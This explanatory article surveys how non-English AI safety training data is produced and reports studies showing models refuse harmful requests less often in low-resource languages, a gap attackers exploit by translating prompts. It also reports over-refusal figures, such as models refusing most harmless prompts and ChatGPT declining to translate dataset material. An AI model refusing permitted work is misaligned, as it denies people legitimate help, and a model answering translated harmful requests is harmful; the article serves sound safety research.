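# The quality of safety training data in languages other than English

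## What is safety training data, and what makes it good in a given language?

Safety training data is what AI developers use to teach a language model which requests to refuse and which to answer. It consists of prompts, model answers, ratings and harm labels, which show whether an item is harmful and in which category. Most of it is in English, although people use the models in many other languages. Safety research also concentrates on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that English came up almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language.

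### What the data contains and how training uses it

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model most of what it knows about languages but does not teach it to reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers train it to do that afterwards.

The simplest safety training data pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. One example might pair a request for help cheating in an exam with a refusal, and another might pair a request for revision tips with the tips themselves. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on thousands of such examples until it produces similar answers to similar prompts.

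Each item of preference data contains two answers to one prompt and a judgment of which is better. In RefusEU, the dataset behind *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), the preferred answer to an unsafe prompt is always a refusal and the other is always unsafe. Developers can use such pairs to train a second model that scores answers, then train the main model to earn high scores. Or they can skip the scoring model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the main model directly so that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other. With either method, the model learns from any difference between the two answers. If the refusals in a Swahili dataset are fluent and the unsafe answers are clumsy, the model may partly learn to favour fluent text.

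Harm labels are used mainly in safety classifiers, which are separate models that read a prompt or an answer and flag it if it looks harmful. Raters, the people paid to judge items, choose each label from a harm taxonomy, the list of categories they have to apply. For a classifier covering many languages, *CREST* (2025) used translation software and language models to translate labelled English data into the other languages.

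Red-teamers write prompts to try to make a model misbehave. On its own, such a prompt can only test a model, but it becomes training data once it has an answer, a pair of answers or a label attached. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used adversarial prompts in both fine-tuning and DPO, mixed with "borderline" prompts that resemble the harmful ones but deserve a helpful answer.

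### Who makes it

A commercial order for safety training data can involve four parties. The lab building the model writes the policy, which sets out what the model must refuse and which categories of harm raters should use. The supplier, a company that sells data work, turns the policy into instructions, finds workers and checks what they produce. The platform is the website or software through which workers receive the work. The contractor is a fluent speaker who writes, translates or rates the data.

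Labs and suppliers keep these deliveries confidential, so the best way to see how the process works is to look at academic projects that hire the same kind of workers. For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) hired native speakers of seven African languages through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They paid $0.50 for each prompt a contractor corrected and $0.20 for each model answer a rater judged. The researchers did the work of both lab and supplier. They wrote the guidelines, opened a private Slack channel for each language, and kept a running list of rulings on awkward cases. Contractors who were unsure could ask the people who had set the rules. In a four-party chain, a question has to pass through more people, and the contractor may have little reason to ask it.

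### Two English prompts on their way to Swahili

TukaBench is a test set, but it describes its construction in unusual detail, and a producer of training data could follow the same steps. It starts from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts. One of the harmful seed prompts (the originals from which other versions are made) asks for a guide to cheating in online exams. Its harmless counterpart has the same wording, except that it asks about getting an edge instead of cheating.

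First, Google Translate put both prompts into Swahili. The translation has to keep the dishonest sense of "cheat" without adding one to "get an edge", and the idiom is the riskier of the two to translate. If the software had chosen a phrase closer to "gain an unfair advantage", the harmless prompt would have become a second harmful one but kept its harmless label.

Next, another program scored the quality of each translation from 0 to 1, and a fallback system retranslated anything below 0.50. A score like this estimates overall quality but doesn't measure whether the translation kept the harmful or harmless intent of the original, so a fluent sentence with a slightly wrong meaning could pass.

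Then a native speaker compared the English with the Swahili, listed the errors and wrote a corrected version. Each prompt took four to six minutes, and the pay worked out to $5 to $7.50 an hour. The project had two such editors per language, but only one of them worked on the JailbreakBench prompts. The 50 prompts that both editors corrected came from a different part of the collection. So the Swahili wording of the exam pair depends on one editor's judgment, apart from spot checks of ten prompts per batch.

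For a further set, the researchers localised the harmful prompts, replacing foreign names and settings with African ones. The exam prompt became a question about the tactics that schools use to cheat in Uganda's national exams. This is a more natural question in East Africa, but it is also a different request, because it is now about cheating by schools, and a journalist or a worried parent might ask it too. Akinode and colleagues acknowledge that the adapted prompts are not direct equivalents of their sources. One local version also does not suit every speaker. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) notes that Swahili is a national and official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and the initials of a Ugandan exam may mean little in Dar es Salaam.

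The team added the harm labels last, copying them from JailbreakBench without asking anyone to judge the prompts again. This probably causes no problems for prompts about exam cheating, but it could for prompts about insults, religion or politics.

Each TukaBench item has only a prompt and a label, but fine-tuning also needs an answer. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a dataset in African languages, the model Grok 3 wrote English refusals for the unsafe prompts and helpful English replies for the safe ones. Google Translate converted these answers, and annotators checked that each translation was still a refusal or a helpful reply, as intended. Answers first written in English can reflect foreign assumptions, for example by recommending a helpline that nobody in the reader's country can call.

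### Four tests of quality

What happened to the exam prompts suggests four tests for good safety data. The meaning survives, the wording is natural, the label is right for that culture, and the dataset includes harmless prompts that closely resemble its harmful ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) sets four very similar requirements for MSafeTemp, a collection of training and test prompts in 60 languages. Its third requirement is narrower, since it calls for local people, places and organisations where they fit but keeps the English idea of harm.

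A training example that loses its meaning in translation can teach a model the wrong behavior. In one Bengali test prompt in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), "drugs" became "medicine". If that prompt were used as training data and paired with a refusal, it would teach a model to refuse questions about medicine. Translators can also change the meaning on purpose, to soften something unpleasant. Translators for *IndicSafe* (2026), a test set for South Asian languages, were told not to tone down harmful intent and to flag untranslatable phrases instead. Reviewers then checked a sample of 50 to 100 prompts in each language.

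Natural wording matters because people often type informally. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, point to an Indonesian test set on which models looked safe when prompts were formal but gave unsafe answers substantially more often when they were colloquial. It is less clear how much of the problem comes from register. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares a model's internal representations of literal and culturally localised prompts. The two sets of representations were similar, and both were only weakly connected to the patterns that the model associates with harm in English. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that better phrasing alone would not make models as safe in these languages as in English.

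A label passes the label test if people who use the language in daily life would make the same judgment. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be a jibe at people of Asian descent who the speaker thinks have adopted Western ways. A rater working from an imported list of slurs would probably mark it harmless.

Near-twins guard against over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which tends to happen when a request resembles a harmful one on the surface. Two English test sets established the idea, and *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) summarises both. XSTest has 250 hand-written safe prompts, and its makers traced many false refusals to single alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. OR-Bench extended the approach to 80,000 prompts. If a model's only training prompts about exams are harmful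 ones paired with refusals, nothing in those examples distinguishes cheating from exams in general.

Without harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, a test can also fail to show that a model refuses too much. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B, it answered only about 0.5% of the translated harmful prompts in one of their test sets, but it also refused 45.1% of the harmless ones. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because such harmless prompts are hard to write. Fluent speakers with safety expertise agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels in the collection but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Models also refuse harmless prompts in English. On TukaBench's harmless prompts, GPT-5.2 refused 72% in English and 68% in Swahili.

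### What makes a language "low-resource"

Researchers commonly class Bengali as a low-resource language, although it has about 230 million native speakers. The term refers to how much digital text and labelled data a language has, not how many speakers. Mustafa and Wu argue that the term conflates three kinds of scarcity.

Data scarcity is a shortage of text for pretraining and fine-tuning. Researchers usually measure it by a language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, or by its number of Wikipedia articles. Bengali is low-resource in this sense, which affects how well some defences work. These defences block any text to which a model assigns low probability, on the theory that attacks look odd. In one test that Mustafa and Wu cite, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali questions. Safety data can be even scarcer than ordinary text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource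 Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists the lack of native-language preference data among the causes of weaker safety.

Evaluation scarcity is a lack of tests designed for the language. Bengali does fairly well on this measure, with at least two purpose-built safety test sets. For one of them, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items by hand. Much of sub-Saharan Africa and Central Asia has nothing comparable.

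Institutional scarcity is a lack of research groups, trained annotators and community representation. It determines whether anyone can fix the other two kinds of scarcity. Speakers alone are not enough, since somebody has to recruit, train and pay them. Projects for these languages often depend on outside funding and on several institutions working together.

A language can be low-resource by one measure and not by another. Swahili makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, the cut-off some researchers use for "low-resource". But *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) treats it as mid-resource, because developers can find more safety datasets in Swahili than in Hausa. The label "low-resource" alone therefore doesn't specify what a language's safety data lacks.

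### Training data and test data

Training data and test data may contain prompts that look identical, but training data is used to change a model and test data is used to measure it. In a test, a researcher sends the prompts to a finished model and usually calculates an unsafe response rate (the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing), and sometimes also an over-refusal rate.

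Outsiders can inspect test sets and open datasets but hardly ever the data a lab has bought. In 2025 Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming.

A fault in a test set means that somebody has measured a model badly, but it does not show that the model's training data has the same fault. Even on an excellent test, a model may have a high unsafe response rate in Swahili because the lab had no Swahili safety data, because the data was poor, or because the model understands Swahili badly. Test sets still provide some evidence about training data, because the people who make each use the same translation software, English seed prompts and harm taxonomies. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that a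 weakness found repeatedly in public test sets also exists in private training data, but the test sets cannot confirm it.

Test sets sometimes become training data. XSafety began as a test set, with 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) used it as the only source of training prompts, so a good XSafety score for the resulting model would be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar requests. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing 2,500 English seed prompts before training, with 2,000 for training and 500 for testing, and keeping every translation and variant in the same set as its seed. The split does not protect against mistakes shared by both sets, and a single model, Gemma 4, translated both.

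## Are models less safe outside English?

On average, models are less safe outside English. Most models tested give unsafe answers more often when a harmful request is in another language than when it is in English, and the difference tends to be largest in low-resource languages. But the difference varies so much between models that any single figure would be misleading, and some models do worse in English. Nearly all the evidence comes from test data.

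### The first measurements

The best-known result concerns GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model in 2023. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested it on 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public test set, in English and in machine-translated versions in twelve other languages. They sorted the answers by hand into unsafe answers, refusals, and unclear answers that neither helped nor refused. These are the results for English and seven of the other languages:

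| Language | Unsafe | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 99.23% | 0.19% |
| Hindi | 6.54% | 91.92% | 1.54% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |

GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to under 1% of the prompts in English and to roughly half of them in Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The rate was below 15% in each of the eight high- and mid-resource languages.

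People usually quote a different number from this paper, 79%, which is the share of prompts that GPT-4 answered unsafely in at least one of the four low-resource languages. That is a sensible measure of the risk from an attacker willing to try several languages, but it is much less informative about the risk to someone who speaks only Guarani. The plain average across the four languages is about 35%. The share of prompts answered unsafely in at least one language was about 22% for the four mid-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource ones.

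Hmong and Guarani look safer than Zulu in the table mostly because GPT-4 performed poorly in them. About two thirds of its answers in Hmong and in Guarani were unclear. It often named the prompt's language or translated the prompt into English instead of responding to it. Other answers repeated phrases, became nonsensical, or explained a sensitive term without giving any instructions. Some misinterpreted the request, for example by treating a computer script as a theatre script. GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong prompts. Of the Hmong answers clear enough to classify, about 86% were unsafe, compared with 76% of those in Zulu. Yong, Menghini and Bach did not establish whether the translation software or GPT-4's limited ability in these languages caused the unclear answers.

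In another 2023 study, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages to build a test set called MultiJail. A separate group of native speakers checked a sample of the translations. GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to 0.95% of the prompts in English, an average of 3.60% in the three high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), and an average of 10.16% in the three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The corresponding rates for ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5, were 0.63%, 4.34% and 14.92%. Both models were roughly three times as likely to answer unsafely in a low-resource language as in a high-resource one.

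Both projects tested Bengali prompts on the same version of GPT-4. The unsafe response rate was 13.27% on the machine-translated AdvBench prompts and 12.70% on the human-translated MultiJail prompts. The prompts were different, so the close match may be partly luck, but it makes it harder to attribute the Bengali gap to poor machine translation. The two projects don't provide an equivalent comparison for Zulu or Hmong.

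Bengali also accounts for much of the MultiJail average for low-resource languages. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses was 28.25% in Bengali but averaged only about 8% in Swahili and Javanese, lower than its 11.32% average in the medium-resource languages (Arabic, Korean and Thai). GPT-4 averaged about 9% in Swahili and Javanese, more than double its medium-resource rate of 4.13%. The amount of text in a language therefore predicted safety only loosely, even in 2023.

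*All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the XSafety test set, also found that all four models it tested were much less safe outside English. The three worst languages were Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. The paper attributes this to how little of each language the models' pretraining data contained. But there is a great deal of Japanese text online, and most researchers would class Japanese as high-resource.

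### How to count failures that appear only after translation

An overall unsafe response rate mixes two kinds of failure. A model may answer a harmful prompt in Swahili that it would have refused in English, or it may answer that prompt in any language. Only the first kind suggests a safety problem specific to Swahili. Researchers can separate the two with a conditional rate, which is the share of prompts handled safely in English that the model handles unsafely in another language.

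Suppose a researcher has 1,000 harmful prompts, and the model handles 900 of them safely in English. When the researcher translates those 900 into language L, the model answers 270 of them unsafely. The conditional rate is 270/900, or 30%.

The calculation excludes the other 100 prompts, which the model had already answered unsafely in English. If 80 of them also drew unsafe answers in language L, the overall unsafe response rate in L would be 350 in 1,000, or 35%, which is 25 percentage points higher than in English. The headline figure could therefore correctly be 25, 30 or 35 for the same answers, and comparisons between papers go wrong when readers overlook which measure each paper uses.

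The conditional rate can also mislead, because models often answer the same prompt differently on different runs. A model might give unsafe answers to a random tenth of 1,000 harmful prompts in every language, including English. Of the 900 prompts it handled safely in English, it would fail about 90 in language L. Its conditional rate would be 10%, even though it is equally safe in both languages. Running the English prompts a second time would show how much of the rate comes from chance variation.

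The measure also excludes prompts that a model answers unsafely in English but refuses in L, so even a model that is safer in L overall will usually have a conditional rate above zero.

### Ten models in 79 languages

The widest recent test is Migone's *Global Security Blind Spots* (2026), which covered ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among prompts that the models handled safely in English, the average share they handled unsafely after translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

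Fernando Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, according to a company press release for a technology conference in Qatar (Welo Data, 2026). The company sells multilingual AI training data, so it stands to gain if labs decide they need more of it, though that does not make its results wrong. In November 2025, it announced a study with a similar finding (Welo Data, 2025). That study also covered ten models and 79 languages, and its research paper, *Global Security Blind Spots*, has the same main title as the October 2026 paper. The later paper is probably a new analysis of the same project, so the two should probably count as one study.

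*The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety*, Welo Data's own account of the 2025 study, says that the researchers used commercial software to translate prompts from five public test sets, including AdvBench and MultiJail. People reviewed some of the translations. An automated grader then marked each answer safe or unsafe, and the company reports high agreement between the grader and human experts. The study produced more than 210,000 answers, which works out at roughly 270 prompts per language for each model.

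Taking English prompts from public test sets may exaggerate the gap. AdvBench has been available since 2023, and labs may have trained their models on its English prompts or close copies. If so, a model could look unusually safe on those prompts in English because it was trained on them, and the translated versions would better measure how it handles unfamiliar requests. Testing this would require new English prompts.

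Migone's 2026 paper includes two warnings, the first about garbled translations. Unsafe answers were concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across the models. In 2025, Welo Data reported that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families, which include many African languages, than in low-resource Indo-European languages, and suggested that scarce data was the reason. But according to the 2026 paper, the ranking of families is confounded with how often the translation software produced degenerate text. A garbled prompt may no longer look harmful, which makes a model less likely to refuse it. Bad translation could therefore explain at least part of why some families look riskier.

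Garbled translations probably do not explain everything. The ranking of families also varied between models, and this variation remained after every control Migone applied. If the models all received the same translations, garbling alone could not have produced those differences.

The second warning is that models' rankings can depend on how the conditional rate is calculated. Migone calculated it in three ways, all intended to estimate the same quantity from the same answers, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on which he used. A company choosing between two models should therefore not rely on their order in a table like this. The finding that safety in English often fails to carry over to other languages is better supported, since even the lowest average was above 20%, though chance variation of the kind described above could account for some of that.

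### When a low unsafe rate is not a sign of safety

Models can still appear safe in a language because they understand it poorly, as they did in Hmong in 2023. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a test of six models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most of the models refused less often and gave unsafe responses more often in the two Nigerian languages than in English. Where models understood little, much of their apparent safety was a failure to engage with the request. In Yoruba, poor comprehension limited the models' responses more than safety training did.

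*The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave harmful answers more often when harmful prompts were in low-resource languages, and also gave irrelevant answers more often. The first effect raises the unsafe response rate and the second lowers it. As a model gets better at Yoruba, fewer of its answers will be irrelevant, so its unsafe response rate could go up unless its safety training improves at the same pace. A low rate today may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for the model's next version.

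Speech models have a similar problem. *RedVox* (2026), a test of eight such models in five languages, has a separate category for answers that are safe only because the model misunderstood the request. It ranks OpenAI's GPT-realtime2 as the safest model overall, but 9.9% of that model's answers fell into this category.

The language of a retrieved web page can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request, even when the user writes only in English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tests ten models on harmful English requests, with each model retrieving a web page either in English or translated into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. The models whose weights are not public refused 49.1% of the time with English pages and 43.2% with translated ones. In another 9.0% of the answers based on translated pages, they did not help the user,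 citing difficulties with the page's language. Wrongly counting those answers as refusals would make the rate appear to rise to 52.2% instead of falling.

This distinction matters for training data as well as for testing. A model needs better language skills if it replies that it cannot read a harmful request, but better safety examples if it reads the request and complies. A lab that counted both responses as "not unsafe" or both as "not a refusal" could easily buy the wrong data.

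### Why the gap depends on the model

Two recent tests of one small open model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, show how much the answer can vary even for the same model. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English. It gave 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to the 375 machine-translated versions in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The counts ranged from five in Tagalog to eight each in Swahili and Bengali, but with only 75 prompts per language, these differences mean almost nothing.

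The paper contrasts its result with the 79% from 2023, but the two figures are calculated differently. The older one counts a prompt as a failure if any of four languages produced an unsafe answer, while the new one averages over languages. The fairer comparison is with the average of about 35% for GPT-4. The difference is still large, but it can't show how much models in general have improved because the two tests also used different models, prompts and languages.

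*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports less reassuring results for the same Llama model. The model refused 97.5% of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. The drop from English was statistically significant in nine of eleven languages. These results differ from the 9.3% partly because the tests measured different things. A model that does not refuse may still give an irrelevant or harmless answer, so refusals can fall by more than unsafe answers rise. The low Turkish score is also hard to explain by the amount of text available in each language, because Turkish has far more text online than Bengali.

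Another model in that study, by contrast, refused unsafe prompts at much the same rate in every language but refused more safe prompts outside English. It refused 6.4% of XSTest's safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

Across the eight speech models in *RedVox*, the unsafe response rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Open models accounted for most of that gap. One of them, Voxtral, reached 28% in Spanish and French, about 15 percentage points above its rate in English, while the proprietary models stayed at or below 3.1% overall. Spanish and French are among the best-supported languages in AI, so a shortage of text probably doesn't explain Voxtral's results. Weak or missing safety training in those languages is a more likely explanation, but the test can't confirm it.

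However, proprietary models are sometimes less consistent across languages than open ones. In the web-page experiment, proprietary models' refusal rate was about six percentage points lower with translated pages than with English ones, while the rate for open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters barely changed, going from 31.6% to 33.4%. The rate for open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters fell from 21.6% to 14.1%. The proprietary models still refused more often than either group of open models.

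A model's safety training in a language and its understanding of that language probably matter most in combination. A model that understands Swahili well but learned to refuse mainly from English examples can give a Swahili speaker a fluent, harmful answer, while one that understands less Swahili might produce nonsense.

Companies may also put safety classifiers around a model, and these can fail in some languages even when the model itself does not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that it is unclear whether the weaker results outside English come from the models, the classifiers or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, which outside researchers cannot do if they only have access to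 the finished product.

A model's safety in English also matters, because a small gap between languages can mean that the model is unsafe in all of them. Welo Data sorted its ten models into four groups. In the group with the widest gap, unsafe response rates were 20 to 25 points higher in low-resource languages than in English. The company describes these models as strongly aligned in English. In the group with the narrowest gap, the difference was under 6 points, but the rates were high in every language.

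Some models are less safe in English than in other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found this for a Llama model, although Olmo and Apertus, two other families of open models, did worse on translated prompts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. One plausible reason is that a model with weak safety training is most useful to an attacker in the language it knows best. Another is that people wrote many harmful test prompts to get past the defences of English-speaking models, and translation may make those prompts less effective. Neither explanation implies that the model received good safety data in the other languages.

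### Which languages the tests cover

The headline figures in system cards, the reports that labs publish on how a new model behaves, are of limited use for judging safety in each language. For example, OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from red-teaming, but an overall improvement like this can hide a decline in smaller languages. Suppose 95% of the prompts in a test are in English and the unsafe response rate on them falls from 2% to 1%. If the rate on the remaining 5% doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall rate still falls, from 2.4% to just under 2%.

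Multilingual tests in safety reports don't always measure safety. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety classifiers, in October 2025, and tested their multilingual performance with a general-knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages. A good score shows that a classifier understands questions in those languages, but not that it would recognise a threat or a slur in them.

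Governments have begun to test models in several languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the main joint exercise, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. According to the Frontier Model Forum's summary, the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested safeguards in five categories of harm. The safeguards against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, were consistently the weakest, especially outside English.

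The exercise also found that human experts and LLM judges (language models used in place of human raters) disagreed materially in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. That casts some doubt on many of the newer figures, which automated graders produced. In the tests of Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, one study used a small safety classifier, and the other had a language model grade each answer against the original English prompt. The measured gap between Yoruba and English will be too small if a judge misses more harm in Yoruba, and too large if it wrongly marks clumsy Yoruba as compliance.

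Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. AILuminate, a test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 areas of harm in English, French and Chinese, and MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. None of these eight languages is African. Migone's study is a rare exception that covers 78 low-resource languages, but this was possible only with translation software that sometimes failed.

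Even a language on the list may be only partly covered. People mix two languages in one message, write in dialect, or type Hindi in Latin letters, and the Frontier Model Forum names all of these as conditions in which a model's behaviour can change. A Hindi score based on formal prompts in Devanagari script may not apply to such messages.

Public tests for some of the most serious harms are especially concentrated in English. These tests measure whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with advanced cyberattacks. Extending them to another language is difficult because it requires people who are both fluent in that language and expert in the technical field. Some of the material also falls under export controls, and each additional translator or translation service increases the risk of a leak.

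In a rare public statement about training data, the Frontier Model Forum also writes that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages", and that where it does, it covers only a handful of high-resource ones. The brief gives no figures and does not name any lab, but the Forum represents the leading developers. Its statement fits the test results, in which models most often fail in languages that such training would have left out. But it would not explain why a model does worse in English, or why Turkish came out below Bengali.

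## Where does non-English safety data come from?

Most of the non-English safety data that outsiders can inspect was translated from English prompts. The cheapest method is to use machine translations without correcting them. Producers who want better data can pay people to correct the translations, adapt them to the local culture or write new prompts. They can also have a language model write the data, and many datasets combine several of these methods. The public does not know how much of the data used in commercial training is machine-translated.

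### Raw machine translation

Translation software can turn one English dataset into many with almost no human work. For example, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) used a translation model from the Chinese company Tencent to translate StrongREJECT, an English test set of 313 harmful prompts, into seven other languages. This added 2,191 test prompts.

Translation is fast and cheap, and it saves labelling because each translated prompt can keep the label of its English original. It also gives every language the same number of prompts in each harm category and lets a lab compare languages prompt by prompt.

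Machine translation saves more money as the dataset grows. PolyGuard, which Mustafa and Wu describe as the largest multilingual safety training corpus so far, has 1.91 million samples, 77% of them machine-translated from English. At the $0.50 per prompt that TukaBench paid its editors, correcting all those translations by hand would cost more than $700,000.

Some producers check a sample instead. For a study of models' internal workings, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) translated English questions with Google Translate and had a human annotator review 100 random prompts. Agreement averaged about 97%, which the paper cites as confirmation that the translations were reliable. But three errors in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true error rate of about 1% to 8%, which would mean 1,000 to 8,000 faulty prompts in a training set of 100,000.

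Producers of safety data may prefer ordinary translation software to a chatbot. Mustafa and Wu report that SafetyBench's developers first tried ChatGPT to translate their test set, which is in Chinese and English. ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers, so they switched to Baidu Translate.

### Translation with human correction

The XSafety test set was translated more carefully. According to *All Languages Matter*, the researchers first used Google Translate, then hired professional translators from a commercial data annotation company to proofread everything twice. The translators changed 15.5% of the items in the first round and 3.4% in the second. The researchers then inspected a random tenth of the data, and more than 99% of it passed.

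Proofreading the 25,200 translations (2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, including the original) cost $3,000, or about 12 cents per translation for both rounds. TukaBench's editors earned roughly four times as much per prompt, but they also had to list the errors they found, and they worked in African languages that translation software probably handles less well.

After one round of professional proofreading, the translators still changed about one item in 30. Some of those changes may have been matters of taste, but a buyer who pays for a single round should expect some mistakes to remain.

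XSafety is also unusual because 13 of its 14 categories come from a Chinese test set and only one comes from an English source. It leaves out the widely used English datasets from OpenAI and Anthropic because models might already have trained on them. Most of its English prompts are therefore translations, while most of the Chinese ones are close to the originals. Yet the four models tested gave unsafe answers to an average of 8.0% of the prompts in English and 16.7% in Chinese, so translation alone is unlikely to explain why models do worse outside English on this test.

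Human correction is a compromise between price and quality. It gives the buyer prompts that a fluent speaker has at least read, and it keeps the matching labels and categories. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* reused XSafety's English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali prompts for training, so any errors the proofreaders missed in those prompts ended up in the training data.

### Localisation

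Localisation goes further than correction because it requires deciding which names, institutions and situations would make sense to local readers. XSafety did a little of this. It removed prompts tied to China, such as one about migrants and crime in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and asked translators to adjust any prompt that did not reflect how people in the target culture would understand the harm. Removing local references is easier than replacing them, but it leaves prompts that are not specific to any place.

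Software can also replace cultural references. To create CultureGuard, a dataset of 386,000 samples, the language model Mixtral adapted English data to other cultures, for example by replacing the US Social Security number with Aadhaar, India's national identity number. Translation software then translated the adapted text. Mustafa and Wu criticise this approach because it changes the references but keeps the Western categories of harm.

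Professional localisation is much more expensive. RTP-LX, a test set in 28 languages, paid between $19 and $54 an hour for transcreators, who rewrite a text for another culture instead of translating it closely. If each prompt took five minutes, about as long as TukaBench's editors spent on a correction, it would cost between $1.60 and $4.50, but rewriting probably takes longer.

A buyer might still choose localisation over new writing because the English dataset shows in advance how many prompts will cover fraud or self-harm, and the buyer can check each local version against its source. This works less well when the local version becomes a different request, as happened to TukaBench's exam prompt.

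### Native authorship

Prompts written by native speakers require the most human work. For AraSafe, a collection of 12,000 Arabic prompts, researchers recruited 110 native speakers from eight countries, who contributed an average of about 110 prompts each. Roughly two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt, so the collection may represent Egyptian Arabic and Egyptian concerns better than those of Morocco or Iraq.

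The main reason to pay for this work is that local writers think of situations that an English seed prompt would not suggest. BengaliMoralBench, for instance, was written by 30 local writers and covers etiquette during planned power cuts and the difference between zakat, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity. Mustafa and Wu conclude that native-authored test sets consistently reveal weaknesses that translated ones miss.

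More than 20 institutions built AfriHate, a hate speech dataset with about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, with money from the Lacuna Fund. They collected the items using culture-specific keywords, and native speakers annotated them. Even so, some of the languages have fewer than 200 examples of hate speech. Training on so few examples would expose a classifier to only a small part of the hate speech that people write.

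A dataset can also start from local rules instead of English prompts. *BabelSafe* (2026) extracted risk categories and detailed rules from 17 regional sources of AI regulation, then used them to build 31,000 training items and 20,000 test items for safety classifiers. The data covers 13 language settings and treats Canadian French separately from French. This method requires suitable written rules, and *BabelSafe* includes no South Asian or sub-Saharan African language.

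### Generation by a language model

When a language model writes the data, people write instructions and check the output instead of writing individual prompts. Yong and colleagues propose an approach based on constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises text according to written principles. Linguists, anthropologists and AI researchers would first write principles describing the harms specific to a culture. A model would then generate a harmful text, criticise it against those principles and rewrite it to be harmless. The harmful and harmless versions would form a preference pair for training, and native speakers would check both the principles and the results.

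Using models to write safety data is attractive because labelled data is slow and expensive for people to produce. Model-written answers can also be good. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had several models answer the same multilingual prompts and kept the answers that its scoring models rated highest. The company reports in *Command A* (2025), its paper on the model of that name, that human evaluators found these answers as good as, or better than, human-written ones in many multilingual datasets. That result concerns multilingual data in general and may not hold for safety data.

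Yong and colleagues' proposal also depends on a model that writes the target language well. Models tend to be weakest in the languages with the least text, which often most need new safety data. Some producers therefore limit what the model has to write, as Neuwinger and colleagues did by building prompts from templates.

### How common each method is

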